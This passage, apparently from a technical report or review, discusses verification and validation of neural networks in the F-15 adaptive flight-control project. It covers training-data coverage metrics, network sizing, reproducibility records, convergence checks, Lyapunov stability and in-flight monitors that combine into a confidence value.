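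A test on these rows could show only that the network had learned the straight lines in the database. To check whether the aircraft's behavior follows those lines, the engineers would have needed measurements that were not used to build the database, such as data from a later wind-tunnel run or from flight.

Ashmore and colleagues treat producing the verification data as a separate task, independent of the training data. The verification set may also include cases that test one particular point and would be unsuitable for training. If engineers instead split one data set at random, Nabney and colleagues want them to record the random seed so that others can repeat the split.

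### An illustration of coverage

Coverage is easier to judge if the reviewer divides each input's range into intervals and counts the combinations of intervals, or cells, that contain data. Suppose a network has three inputs (Mach number, altitude and angle of attack), each divided into ten intervals. This makes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 cells. Adding sideslip as a fourth input, also with ten intervals, makes 10,000.

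Suppose the training set has 800 samples, the number that Liu and colleagues used to draw the boundary of normal flight for their novelty detector. Each sample can fill only one cell, so coverage can be at most 80 per cent with three inputs and 8 per cent with four. Real coverage would be lower because some samples would share a cell. If the samples fell at random, the expected coverage with three inputs would be about 55 per cent. Samples from a single flight would cover much less, because an aircraft in steady flight stays in a few cells.

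A filled cell may still contain bad data. The count depends only on the inputs, so a sample with the wrong coefficient counts as much as a correct one. The count also doesn't distinguish interpolated samples from measured ones.

One sample in an interval also does not show that the data there are dense enough. If the reviewer divides the F-15's speed range of Mach 0.2 to 1.6 into ten equal intervals, one of them runs from Mach 0.90 to 1.04. A single sample at Mach 0.91 fills that interval but gives no information about the rapid changes near the speed of sound. Smaller intervals would help there, but doubling the number of intervals for all four inputs would raise the number of cells from 10,000 to 160,000.

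Nabney and colleagues define a network as interpolating where its training data are dense and extrapolating where they are sparse, even if the sparse region lies well inside the outer limits of the data. By this definition, a network with 8 per cent coverage may be extrapolating over much of its operating range.

### How much data is enough

The only threshold for the amount of data in the 2002 report is a rule about size. Mackall and colleagues relate the number of training samples, N, to the number of weights, W, and the permitted error, e:

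N = W / e

For an error of 1 per cent, the training set should have 100 samples for every weight. A small network with three inputs, six hidden units and one output has 3 × 6 + 6 = 24 weights, counting one for each input to each unit. It would need 2,400 samples for an error of 1 per cent and 480 for an error of 5 per cent. The smallest F-15 training sets, with about 500 records, would therefore be large enough for such a network at an error of 5 per cent but not at 1 per cent.

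The rule does not depend on where the samples lie, so a training set with all 2,400 samples at Mach 0.2 would satisfy it, as would one padded with interpolated rows. The requirement to cover the entire domain is meant to prevent such clustering, but it does not specify how closely the samples should be spaced. The reviewer must therefore judge whether the data are adequate.

The guidebook probably does not give a firm number for how large a training set must be. Pullum, its lead author, later wrote in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element* that there are no strong guarantees about when a data set is large enough. Nabney and colleagues likewise found few objective statistical tests of whether data are good or representative.

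### Covering combinations instead of cells

Aviation's strict coverage rules for conventional software apply to the code. Kuhn and colleagues point out that even perfect code coverage reveals little about the response to rare inputs. A network with fixed weights runs much the same code for every input, so a few tests could exercise all of it.

Combinatorial coverage applies the idea to data, and it avoids the explosion in the number of cells by considering only a few inputs at a time. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define it as

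coverage = combinations of t inputs present in the data / all valid combinations of t inputs

In the illustration with four inputs, there are six ways to choose a pair of inputs, and each pair has 10 × 10 combinations, for a total of 600. Each sample contains six of these combinations, so 800 well-chosen samples can cover all 600 even though they fill at most 8 per cent of the cells. For three inputs at a time, there are 4,000 combinations. Each sample contains four, so 800 samples can cover at most 3,200 of them, or 80 per cent.

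This is useful only if problems come from a few inputs at a time. *TestifAI* (2026) describes this as an assumption of the method and notes that covering larger combinations takes more work. According to Cody and colleagues, experience with conventional software supports the assumption. But an aerodynamic coefficient can depend on five inputs together, so a reviewer of the F-15's data would have needed an aerodynamic reason to check only pairs of inputs.

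Cody and colleagues also use a version that compares two data sets by calculating the share of combinations in one that are missing from the other. If flight data contained 500 pairs and the training set lacked 50 of them, the result would be 10 per cent, and the reviewer would have a list of the missing pairs.

To test the idea, they trained a network on images of upright handwritten digits and then showed it digits turned by up to 90 degrees. Accuracy fell from 99 per cent on upright digits to 44 per cent at 45 degrees. At that angle, the network correctly classified 49 per cent of the images whose pairs all appeared in the training data, but only 18 per cent of those with at least one missing pair. Missing combinations therefore identified harder cases, which answers an earlier criticism that coverage is unrelated to errors on natural inputs.

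The overall coverage figure was a poorer guide. The share of pairs in the turned images that were missing from the training data stayed between 5 and 10 per cent at every angle, while accuracy fell to 17 per cent. The share of pairs in the training data that were missing from the turned images did rise steadily as accuracy fell. But this connection disappeared when the researchers left out the only one of their four image descriptions that was sensitive to rotation. As with the flap setting, the result depends heavily on choosing the right inputs to count.

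### Measuring completeness and representativeness

The most developed method from 2026 comes from the German Aerospace Center, which applied it to networks that advise pilots on how to avoid collisions. The method has two parts because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for data that are both complete and representative. The agency does not set numerical thresholds.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for checking whether the data are complete. The method divides the inputs into cells, as in the illustration, but first removes cells that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety. For instance, two aircraft that are only a few seconds from passing each other cannot collide if their altitudes differ greatly. Such rules cut the number of cells by about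 60 per cent. The data pass only if every remaining cell contains at least one sample. Otherwise, the method lists the empty cells, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, deal with representativeness, meaning whether the data have the right proportions. For each input, engineers first set down the distribution they expect, preferably from real flights. Failing that, they use simulations, a physical argument or expert knowledge, and they record the reason. They then compare the expected share of each interval, P, with its actual share in the data, Q. One of the two measures is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

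D = Σ P × ln(P / Q)

The divergence is zero when the shares match. Suppose a network's data should be split equally between low and high speeds, but 90 per cent come from low speeds. Both intervals contain data, so coverage is 100 per cent, but the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1), or about 0.51. On the proposed scale, a divergence below 0.15 is good and one of 0.5 or more is a failure, so these data fail.

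The second measure, Cramér's V, comes from the chi-squared test, a standard check of whether data fit a distribution, but removes the effect of sample size. The researchers rejected the chi-squared test itself because, with 1.97 million rows of data, it failed even an input that matched its expected distribution almost perfectly.

In the trial, the data on the altitude difference between two aircraft fell in almost 90 per cent of the intervals. But most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the expected distribution spread across 2,800 feet in each direction. The divergence was 1.04, a clear failure, but Cramér's V was 0.17, which counts as good. The results differed largely because empty intervals greatly increase the divergence. The altitude data would have failed in any case, since the method also requires data in every interval.

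The researchers acknowledge that the expected distribution was partly to blame. They had assumed a broad spread, but real encounters cluster around small altitude differences. They also proposed the thresholds themselves and have not yet varied them by how much each input matters for safety.

With these methods, someone reviewing the F-15's training data could have listed the combinations that were missing and measured how far the data departed from the expected pattern of flight. The older instruction to cover the entire domain gave no way to do either. But both methods examine only the inputs, so they would not have detected the interpolated rows or any wrong coefficient. Stefani and colleagues describe covering a cell as necessary for correct behaviour but not a guarantee of it.

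Judging the data on rare conditions requires both methods. Data in the same proportions as ordinary flight contain very few dangerous encounters. The completeness check requires data in every cell that represents a dangerous encounter, however unlikely, but a single sample per cell is enough to pass, and a reviewer may reasonably want many more.

Both methods also depend on a correct operating range. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) argues that ranges written by experts are often incomplete, especially where one input limits another, and derives the range from collected data instead. Each sample supports a small region around itself, and a new condition counts as inside the range if nearby samples give it enough support. This approach could find a limit such as the F-15's stepped boundary without anyone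 specifying it. But using the same data to set the range and to prove that they cover it is risky, because the range could omit a dangerous condition that nobody recorded.

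## Choosing the network's structure and recording the choice

Good training data cannot make up for a network of the wrong kind or size. In *Introduction*, Beale attributes many errors and cases of poor performance to users who choose unsuitable networks, architectures or learning methods. A reviewer therefore has to approve the structure as well as the data, starting with the decision to use a network at all.

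### Whether the job needs a network

An obvious alternative to the F-15's pre-trained network was to store the aerodynamic database's values in a table and interpolate between them. A reviewer can trace each output of a table to a few stored numbers, and a wrong entry affects only nearby flight conditions.

The network's main advantage was probably its small size, given the limit of 512 kilobytes of permanent memory. Storing one four-byte value for each record in the largest training set, which had about 100,000 records, would take about 400,000 bytes, and that is only one of the 34 data sets. A network with 101 weights takes 404 bytes. This comparison overstates the network's advantage, because a table would not need the interpolated rows that were added to the training data. A reviewer could reasonably ask how large a table of the same accuracy would be.

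The case for DCS was different because part of the system had to learn in flight. That part did not have to be a neural network, since a table updated during flight could also have stored corrections. But the table would have been limited to a fixed grid, whereas DCS can put its nodes where the data occur.

Choosing a network also makes approval harder. Kurd and Kelly report in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* that no analytical methods exist for certifying networks. They say safety-critical systems therefore typically use networks only to give advice, if at all.

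### Matching the type of network to the problem

The guidebook by Pullum and colleagues has a separate section on network selection, and a chapter of Taylor's methods volume proposes validating networks through "taxonomic evaluation". A taxonomy sorts networks by features such as how signals flow through them and how they learn. A reviewer can compare those features with what the problem requires, which is validation rather than verification.

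Hudson and Postma (1995) describe a comparable scheme in *Choosing and using a neural net*, which matches the features of a problem to those of known architectures. If none fits, they advise asking whether a network is the right tool.

The F-15's pre-trained network had to produce continuous values, its engineers had the correct answers in advance, and the answers depended only on the current flight condition. These conditions suit a feedforward network, in which signals never loop back, so earlier inputs cannot affect the present output. Feedback loops would have added unnecessary memory, and testers would have had to try sequences of inputs instead of single ones. A map of local nodes is a better fit for DCS, because the answers arrived only during flight and a correction for one flight condition was not supposed to disturb the others.

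Matching narrows the choice of type but doesn't determine the size. Ashmore and colleagues observe that engineers select a model based on the type of problem, the amount and structure of the data, and often their own experience. A reviewer can check the problem type and data against the requirements, but can judge choices based on experience only if the engineers write down their reasons.

### What the reviewer has to approve

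Some of the F-15's small networks took only Mach number, altitude and angle of attack as inputs, while others also took sideslip and rudder deflection. Mackall and colleagues note that choosing the inputs required a good understanding of aeronautics, so whoever approves them needs that understanding too.

The software also removed the sign from sideslip and rudder deflection before passing them to the network. This treats left and right as mirror images, which is reasonable for an intact aircraft but wrong for one damaged on one side, and the DCS network would have had to learn the difference.

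The specification called for one or two hidden layers of nodes between the inputs and the output, but it did not give the number of nodes in either. A reviewer cannot approve a structure from that description. The design should list the nodes in every layer of every network.

The activation function was a digital approximation to the hyperbolic tangent. The reviewer should approve the approximation, because a network trained with the exact curve and flown with an approximate one would give slightly different outputs in flight than in training. In his appendix to the 2002 report, Schumann advises checking library functions over their entire range, after an experience with a poor one on a small Lego computer.

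The activation function also affects how hard a relationship is to learn. Schumann gives the example of a single hyperbolic tangent node that must learn to output its input. The curve resembles the required straight line only near zero, so one weight has to shrink the input and another has to enlarge the result. To keep the error below about 0.01, the two weights must be roughly 0.17 and 5.8 for inputs up to 1, and roughly 0.00017 and 5,800 for inputs up to 100. Schumann found that training on a wide range was extremely slow, if it worked at all. A linear node would need only one weight, equal to 1.

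The last item is the learning rule. The F-15 specification required the Levenberg-Marquardt method, which changes the weights at each step by

change = −(H + λI)⁻¹g

Here g is the slope of the error with respect to each weight, H describes how those slopes change, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number that the algorithm adjusts. When λ is large, the method takes small steps in the direction that reduces the error fastest. When λ is near zero, it uses the curvature to move more directly toward the minimum.

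The matrix H has an entry for every pair of weights, so it has 2,601 entries for a network with 51 weights and 10,201 for one with 101. This method is the specification's preferred choice for medium-sized problems. A much larger network could need a different learning rule, which the reviewer would also have to approve.

### Finding the right size

Mackall and colleagues train a network on increasingly complex data until it reaches the least error with the fewest weights. For an aerodynamic coefficient, the first training set might cover only low speeds, and a later one might add speeds near the speed of sound. A network large enough for the first set may be too small for the second, so engineers have to reconsider the size as the data become more complex. They can either enlarge a small network or shrink a large one.

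Their instruction contains two goals that can conflict, and they do not explain how to trade one against the other. A simple case shows the difficulty. Take a network with three inputs, one hidden layer of h nodes and one output. Each hidden node needs three weights and a bias, which is a constant added to its weighted sum. The output needs a weight for each hidden node and its own bias. The total is

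3h + h + h + 1 = 5h + 1

A network with ten hidden nodes therefore has 51 weights and biases, and one with twenty has 101. Two hidden layers of ten nodes each would have 161. At an error of 5 per cent, the rule relating data to weights requires at least 1,020 samples for the ten-node network and 2,020 for the twenty-node one.

Suppose engineers train networks on 2,100 samples and hold out another 500. The results below are invented, and errors are root-mean-square, as a percentage of the output's range.

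| Hidden nodes | Weights and biases | Training error | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 51 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 101 | 1.9 | 4.8 |

The five-node network performs badly even on its training samples, so it is probably too small. The twenty-node network has the lowest training error, but its error on new samples is more than twice as high, which suggests that it has fitted peculiarities of the training set. The engineers should choose the ten-node network because it does best on new samples, even though its training error is higher than the twenty-node network's.

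One training run for each size is not enough, however. Mackall and colleagues point out that the smallest adequate network may need a very specific set of weights that is hard to find, while a larger network has more ways to fit the data. The five-node network may have started from poor weights. Engineers should train each size from several sets of starting weights and compare the held-out errors. If the error varies by half a percentage point between runs, a difference of 0.1 points between two sizes means little, and the smaller network is the sensible choice.

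Engineers often call the held-out samples a validation set. Ashmore and colleagues warn that this validation, which developers repeat during training, is not the independent assessment that software engineers call validation. Engineers still need separate data for the final test.

Engineers can also plan the comparison as an experiment. At NASA, Campbell (2021) designed one to measure how architecture and training affected a network for detecting loss of control in commercial transport aircraft. Varying several choices in the same experiment can reveal, for example, that a second layer helps only when training lasts longer.

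### Approving a network that adds nodes

A DCS network adds nodes as it learns, so its size depends on the flight. In the usual form of the algorithm, the network keeps a running total of the error at each node and inserts a new node where the total is highest. The reviewer has to approve this growth rule and its limits instead of a final structure.

The rule for adding nodes should state how much error justifies a new node, how often one may be added and how many the network may hold. The F-15's DCS code did not request extra memory while running, so the number of nodes must have been limited. The reviewer also needs to know what happens at that limit. If the network can then only move existing nodes, learning about new damage could erase a correction for another flight condition.

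The limit also affects timing, because the program must find the nearest node for every reading. The number of possible links also grows quickly. In the DCS network that Liu and colleagues ran, each reading had seven numbers, so 200 nodes that stored all seven would hold 1,400 numbers, but they could have up to 19,900 links between them. With 400 nodes, the maximum is 79,800 links. Timing tests should therefore use a full network, because a newly started one would finish sooner.

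DCS also removes links, a step Mackall and colleagues call pruning. They give pruning particular attention in V&V because a point near the edge of a region must still receive its output from the right node. A reviewer can check this by comparing the outputs on both sides of an edge before and after pruning.

A brief disturbance should not cause the network to grow. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* describes a detector, studied on the F-15 system, that distinguishes passing disturbances from failures by how unusual the data are and how long they stay that way. Designers could let the network grow only after such a detector confirms a failure, but the aircraft would then adapt more slowly to real damage.

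### Records that let another team repeat the training

The guidebook by Pullum and colleagues has a section on configuration management of training and design. Configuration management means keeping track of each version of a product and everything that went into it. Another team can usually reproduce a conventional program from its source code and build tools, but to reproduce a network they also need the history of its training.

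A question on a software company's user forum, *NeuralNetworkTrain variability*, shows why. The poster, jdorsey, trained a network with 18 hidden nodes several times, for a million iterations each time, using the same data and settings. The error differed from run to run. According to the reply, the program started each run with pseudo-random weights.

A seed is the number that determines such a random sequence. TIBCO's *SANN*, a neural network package, lets users set the seed or have the program take it from the computer's clock. Its manual recommends the clock, which means no two analyses are the same. This is useful for trying different starts, but a safety project must at least record the seed each time.

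To repeat the training, another team would need:

- the exact training, held-out and test samples, their order and scaling, and a note of any flight conditions that the engineers removed
- the starting weights as well as the seeds, because a new version of the software may turn the same seed into different weights
- the structure, activation function, learning rule and stopping rule, with all their settings
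- any existing network that the engineers used as a starting point
- the versions of the training program and its libraries, and the type of processor
- the final weights and the error curves
- every rejected design, with its results and the reason for rejecting it

The F-15 project fell short on the first item because nobody recorded which networks had a reduced flight envelope. Its network also existed in several versions, including Ada, C and Matlab, so a record has to identify which version produced each result. Mackall and colleagues warn that requirements-tracking tools may be unable to store graphs, and that a project may also need to keep the software for viewing them.

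A reviewer needs records of the rejected designs to judge the chosen one. If a project tries five sizes with ten starts each, it has 50 networks to choose from, and the one with the lowest held-out error may be ahead partly by luck. A reviewer who sees only that network cannot tell how many others the project tried. Fifty runs for each of the F-15's 34 training sets would have made 1,700 runs, so the training program should write the records automatically.

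Retraining the network from complete records may not reproduce the weights exactly. Processors and libraries round numbers differently, and Schumann warns that small rounding errors can grow from one iteration to the next. The two teams should therefore agree in advance how closely the outputs must match. For DCS, they also need the recorded flight data, divided into the same blocks, because the network learned from several samples at a time.

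### Whether "fewest weights" is still good advice

Mackall and colleagues caution that a network with too many weights may perform poorly on new data. The invented twenty-node network behaves that way, but the warning does not hold for all networks. Today's large language models have billions of weights or more and still handle text they never saw in training.

Researchers have also found a pattern called double descent, in which a network's error on held-out data can fall as the network grows, rise near the size at which it can just fit every training sample, and then fall again. An engineer who stopped at twenty nodes would not know whether 2,000 nodes might do better than ten.

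The rule relating data to weights fails here too. With as many weights as samples, it gives an error of 100 per cent, yet some networks of that size perform well on new data. The number of weights is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy. An outline of AS6983, a draft aviation standard for machine learning, calls for training a model to meet a performance target (Cofer, 2023).

Small networks still suit a flight controller for other reasons. They fit in limited memory, run quickly and have fewer weights to analyse. The number of grid points to test depends on the inputs rather than the network's size, but a larger network's output may vary more between those points. Much of the evidence for very large networks also concerns average performance on images and text, whereas the F-15 specification limited the largest error as well as the average.

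For a network like the F-15's, engineers could try some much larger designs, discard any that exceed the error limits on held-out data, and choose the smallest of the rest. If only a large one passes, they can try to shrink it by removing weights. Some pruning methods use H, the matrix from the learning rule, to choose which ones. The engineers would repeat the held-out tests after each removal and stop before the largest error exceeds its limit.

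## Checking that learning converges

Training has converged when the error or the weights settle towards a stable value. A comparison between network sizes is fair only if every training run has converged. If engineers stop training a twenty-node network too early, its error reflects the unfinished training rather than the number of nodes.

Engineers had to check convergence once for the F-15's pre-trained network, on the ground, and could repeat a failed run. An online learner such as DCS has to converge again each time the aircraft's behaviour changes, in flight and within seconds. The checks on training come from the 2002 Dryden and Ames report, and those on in-flight learning come mostly from West Virginia University. The Fairmont facility managed some of the university's funding.

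### How step size and curvature control training

In an appendix to the report by Mackall and colleagues, Schumann describes training as a loop. Each time through, the algorithm chooses a direction and a step length, changes the weights accordingly, and decides whether to stop. Gradient descent, the simplest version, always moves in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

Near a minimum, the error is usually close to a quadratic bowl. With two weights, the bowl is

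E = ½(λ₁u² + λ₂v²)

where u and v are the distances of the weights from their best values. The curvatures λ₁ and λ₂ give how sharply the error rises in each direction. (This λ is not the adjustable number in the Levenberg-Marquardt rule.) The slope along u is λ₁u, so a step of size η changes u to

u − ηλ₁u = (1 − ηλ₁)u

Every step therefore multiplies the distance by 1 − ηλ. Suppose the curvature is 100 for u and 1 for v. A step size of 0.021 multiplies u by −1.1, so the weight overshoots its best value and ends up 10 per cent further away on the other side. After fifty steps it is more than 100 times as far away as when it started. Preventing this requires a step size below 0.02, which reduces v by less than 2 per cent per step.

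The best fixed step size is 2/(100 + 1), which multiplies u by −99/101 and v by 99/101. The number of steps needed to shrink both distances a thousandfold is

n = ln 1000 / ln(101/99) ≈ 345.4

or 346 whole steps. If the curvatures are 4 and 1, the best step size is 2/5, each step shrinks the distances to 0.6 of their previous size, and 14 steps are enough.

The condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. It is 100 in the slow case and 4 in the fast one. Schumann explains that the bowl is almost round when this number is near 1, and a long, narrow valley when it is large. A step of a sensible length along the valley would run into the opposite wall if taken across it.

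The F-15's Levenberg-Marquardt method works better because it accounts for curvature. Each step multiplies the distance by μ/(λ + μ), where λ is the curvature and μ is the method's adjustable number. With μ = 1 and curvatures of 100 and 1, each step shrinks u to 1/101 of its size and v to half, so the thousandfold reduction takes ten steps. Each step requires more calculation than one of gradient descent.

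No method converges on every problem. Schumann reports a trial of several algorithms on Rosenbrock's "banana" function, a standard test with a curved valley and one minimum. In its usual form, the condition number at the minimum is about 2,500. From the same starting point, one algorithm followed the valley to the minimum in a few steps, another took shorter and shorter steps until it stalled far from the minimum, and a third suddenly diverged. The function is smooth and has only two variables, far fewer than the number of weights in any useful network.

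### How scaling changes the curvature

Badly scaled inputs are a common cause of narrow valleys. For a single linear unit whose inputs average zero and are uncorrelated, the curvature along each weight is proportional to the mean square of its input, so inputs with standard deviations of 10 and 1 give a condition number of 100. Dividing each input by its standard deviation makes the curvatures equal, and gradient descent can then reach the minimum in one step.

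If the standard deviations in raw flight data are 10,000 feet for altitude and 0.4 for Mach number, their ratio is 25,000 and the condition number is 625 million. Gradient descent would then need about two billion steps for the thousandfold reduction.

Schumann points out that changing units changes the direction gradient descent takes, but Newton's method adjusts automatically because it uses the full curvature. Levenberg-Marquardt starts out like gradient descent, so its users still have to scale the inputs. Even with well-scaled data, two hidden nodes that compute nearly the same thing create a direction with almost no curvature.

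A reviewer can ask for the condition number, but Schumann warns that calculating it exactly takes a lot of computation for a network with many weights. A faster method factorises the curvature matrix H into triangular and diagonal matrices, then divides the largest diagonal entry by the smallest. The result is a lower bound on the condition number, so a result of one million proves that the problem is badly conditioned. The problem may still be badly conditioned if the result is only ten.

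### When to stop

Mackall and colleagues want the checkers to verify the stopping rule in the requirements and again in the design. Schumann reviews the common rules in an appendix and concludes that none suits every problem. The table shows how each rule can mislead.

| Training stops when | How this can mislead | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The error falls below a limit | Very small outputs can meet the limit before the network has learned anything | The outputs against the desired values |
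| The slope of the error falls below a limit | A change of units can make the slope small | The slope relative to the sizes of the error and the weights |
| The relative slope falls below a limit | Rounding errors can distort it when the error is close to zero | The result at higher numerical precision |
| The weights almost stop changing | The algorithm may be stuck | The slope and curvature |
| A set number of steps has passed | Training may be unfinished or stuck | The slope and curvature |

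Rounding can also stop training immediately. When the desired and actual outputs are both very large, a computer may calculate their difference as zero, and the program then accepts a network that is still wrong.

A limit on the number of steps is a useful safeguard, and Schumann considers it essential for online training, which has to finish on time. But it limits the total time only if every step takes equally long. Schumann timed a library's sine function and found that its running time depended substantially on the input. Engineers therefore have to time the slowest step rather than the average one.

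### What a flat error curve can hide

Engineers usually follow training on a graph of the error, but the curve can level off before the weights reach their best values. This happens in the bowl with curvatures of 100 and 1. Suppose both weights start at a distance of 1 from their best values, which gives an error of 50.5, and the step size is 0.01. The first step reduces u to zero and the error to about 0.49. On a graph that runs up to 50, the curve looks flat from then on. But v has fallen by only 1 per cent, and after another hundred steps it is still more than a third of its starting value.

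The curve can also flatten because nodes have saturated. The hyperbolic tangent is nearly flat at its ends. At a weighted sum of 5, its slope is about 0.00018, so any correction that training passes back through the node shrinks more than 5,000-fold. Mackall and colleagues warn that such corrections can round to zero, which stops learning regardless of the error, and mention double-precision arithmetic as a remedy.

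At a true minimum, the slope is zero and the error rises in every direction. Mackall and colleagues suggest testing this with H. At the kind of minimum they describe, H is positive definite, meaning that every curvature is positive. Suppose the error varies as u² − v² around some value. The slope is zero at u = v = 0, so a rule based on slope would stop there, even though moving along v would still reduce the error. The test on H detects this because one of the curvatures is negative.

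The reviewer has to compute H from the actual second derivatives. According to the F-15 specification, Levenberg-Marquardt only estimates H, by adding up products of slopes. Such a sum can never contain a negative curvature, so checking the training program's own H would not reveal the problem. The reviewer should also expect the check to fail occasionally at an acceptable minimum, since a redundant node can make one of the curvatures zero.

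A confirmed minimum may still be only local, meaning lower than its surroundings but higher than the lowest point overall. Schumann says no training algorithm of this kind guarantees finding the lowest point. Repeating the training from different starting weights can help reveal a poor minimum. If nine runs end with an error near 3 per cent and one ends at 6, that run has probably reached a poorer minimum. Even if all ten agree, they may have missed a better one, but this matters little if the network meets its error limits.

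### Why reaching the minimum is not enough

Learning converges to a minimum of the error on the training set, and the training set can be wrong. In the hypothetical case where the pitching response is entered as 0.005 instead of 0.010, a perfectly converged network would return exactly 0.005.

The error is also an average. Suppose a network is wrong by 1 per cent on 9,990 records and by 40 per cent on the other ten. Its root-mean-square error is about 1.6 per cent, well within the F-15's limit of 5 per cent, but its largest error is far above the limit of 15 per cent. More training may not help, because the weights that minimise the average error can still produce large errors on those ten records. If the ten all lie near the speed of sound, the aircraft has a dangerous region that does not show up in the error curve and has to be found by testing the finished network.

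### Stability when the target moves

An online learner has no finished state to test, so engineers look for a proof that its learning will settle. They usually use a Lyapunov function, which reduces the state of a system to one number, V, that acts like a distance from a resting point. As Liu and colleagues define it, V is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else in the region, and never increases from one step to the next. A system with such a function is stable, meaning that if it starts near the resting point, it stays near it. If V always decreases, the system also approaches the resting point.

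In the bowl, V can be u² + v². With the best step size, each step multiplies V by (99/101)², or about 0.96, so V always falls. With a step size of 0.021, V eventually grows and the proof fails. The F-15 project planned to use a Lyapunov proof. Mackall and colleagues list the properties that a checker should confirm one by one. Besides those already mentioned, V must be smooth and must grow without limit as the state moves away from rest.

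Such a proof assumes that the resting point does not move. *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks* (Yerramalla, 2005) proves that DCS and two other kinds of network converge within a bounded time, but only for data that do not vary. When an aileron jams, the right correction changes and V jumps. The proof can then cover the recovery if nothing else changes in the meantime.

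If the aircraft keeps changing, the network may never catch up. Suppose the best value of v moves by a distance d before every step. A learner that keeps 99/101 of the gap at each step ends up trailing by 49.5d, while one that keeps 0.6 of it trails by only 1.5d. DCS does not learn by gradient descent, but its speed matters for the same reason, so a proof that learning eventually settles is of little use to a pilot without a limit on how long that takes.

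### Watching the learning in flight

The West Virginia researchers' answer was to calculate quantities similar to V during flight and see whether they fell. Mladenovski (2004), in *Information fusion schemes for real time risk assessment in adaptive control systems*, defines the four they used for DCS. Each measures a distance from the latest reading to part of the network's map:

- the nearest node
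- the second-nearest node
- the nodes linked to the nearest one, on average
- the connected nodes outside that neighbourhood, on average

The distances shrink as learning moves the nodes towards the data. Liu and colleagues call these functions "Lyapunov-like". They do not prove stability, because an unfamiliar reading can raise them at any moment. The monitor is meant to detect these rises. An engineer can also watch four graphs instead of the several dozen needed to follow every dimension of the data separately.

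Liu and colleagues tested the monitors on the same two simulated failures as the novelty detector (the jammed stabilator and the half-missing aileron). Each failure began at frame 100 of 200. The monitors showed no prominent spikes before the stabilator jammed. All four rose sharply at frame 100. They fell back towards zero within about fifty frames, or two and a half seconds, of the stabilator failure, but took longer to recover from the aileron failure.

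The novelty detector, whose scores jumped at the same moment, examines the data instead of the network. It applies a mathematical transformation to the normal flight data, then finds the smallest sphere that encloses them. The transformation lets the boundary take an irregular shape in the original measurements. The user chooses how far outside the boundary a reading may lie before it counts as abnormal. With a larger allowance, the boundary is rougher and the detector catches fewer abnormal readings.

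The two tools can give different results without either being wrong. If a damaged aircraft keeps producing abnormal data long after the network has learned to represent them, the novelty score stays high while the monitors return to zero.

A small distance means only that the nodes match the readings the network received, so Liu and colleagues go too far in taking that return to zero as a sign that the network has accommodated the failure. If the parameter-identification routine supplies a wrong derivative, DCS can learn it thoroughly and the monitors will show no problem. The monitors test convergence in flight, but like a low training error on the ground, they can't show whether the data were correct.

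### Combining four monitors into one confidence value

A pilot cannot study four graphs after the aircraft loses part of a wing, so Bojan Cukic's group at West Virginia University combined the monitors into one measure of confidence in the network. This work also became a chapter of Taylor's methods volume. Mladenovski, one of Cukic's students, explains the calculation in full.

The program first divides each monitor's value by the largest value that monitor has produced so far, which gives a number between 0 and 1. It treats this number as the degree of belief that the network is wrong. Two beliefs, x and y, combine by a rule that Robin Murphy developed for mobile robots:

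combined belief = (xy)ⁿ / [(xy)ⁿ + ((1 − x)(1 − y))ⁿ]

The program combines the result with the third monitor's belief and then with the fourth's. Confidence is 1 minus the final belief.

The exponent n reflects how independent the monitors are. Setting n to 1 assumes they are fully independent, so their agreement counts as strong confirmation, and four beliefs of 0.3 would give a confidence of about 0.97. That assumption would be a mistake here because all four monitors measure the same network. Mladenovski chose 0.5, admitting that their dependence was not well understood. With n = 0.5, the same four beliefs give a confidence of 0.7.

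With this exponent, the order matters because the last monitor added has the most influence. Mladenovski proved that sorting the beliefs from smallest to largest gives the highest combined belief, and therefore the lowest confidence, while the reverse order gives the highest confidence. The program reports both confidence values. For example, if the monitors read 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, confidence lies between 0.37 and 0.80.

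The gap between the two confidence figures measures how much the monitors differ, and Mladenovski treats a wide gap as a further warning. If all four monitors read 0.9, both figures are 0.1 and the gap is zero, even though the network has a serious problem. The gap is therefore useful only alongside the confidence figures.

An alternative method uses fuzzy logic, which works with overlapping categories instead of sharp limits. It grades each of the four monitors as good, normal or bad, applies a rule to each of the 81 possible combinations and produces a single confidence value. It could also drive a traffic-light display that shows green when the crew can trust the network and red when they cannot.

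Mladenovski tested both methods on nine simulated runs, seven with failures and two without. Losing half the left stabilator had the greatest effect. Confidence under Murphy's rule fell below 0.4, and the network remained untrustworthy for about sixty frames, or three seconds. When the right aileron jammed at −3 degrees, confidence fell only to between 0.8 and 0.9 and recovered within half a second. The methods differed when the aileron jammed at +3 degrees. The lower figure from Murphy's rule dropped to about 0.7, but the fuzzy value barely changed. In the two runs without a failure, confidence stayed high.

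The half-missing aileron is the most troubling case because it appeared more severe than the jammed stabilator in one study and less severe in the other. In Liu and colleagues' study, the network took longer to recover from the aileron failure than from the jammed stabilator. In Mladenovski's run, the monitors reached no more than 0.2 after the aileron failure and confidence dipped slightly for a short time, while the stabilator jammed at 3 degrees caused a large drop in confidence.

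The scaling may be responsible. Mladenovski notes that the monitors usually read very high when a network starts learning, and every later value is divided by that early peak. If a monitor peaks at 10 at the start, a later failure that raises it to 2 is recorded as 0.2, but if it peaks at 2, the same failure is recorded as 1. The confidence value therefore depends partly on how the flight began, and a value of 0.7 does not mean the network has a 70 per cent chance of being right.

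### Learning in blocks

The monitors were designed for a network that learns from one reading at a time. Mladenovski ran DCS this way, but the DCS that Mackall and colleagues describe learned in blocks. According to *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, the stability monitors are not effective when the network learns from a buffer of stored data, because they are built to capture rapid changes. The favourable simulator results therefore may not carry over to the version that learned in blocks.

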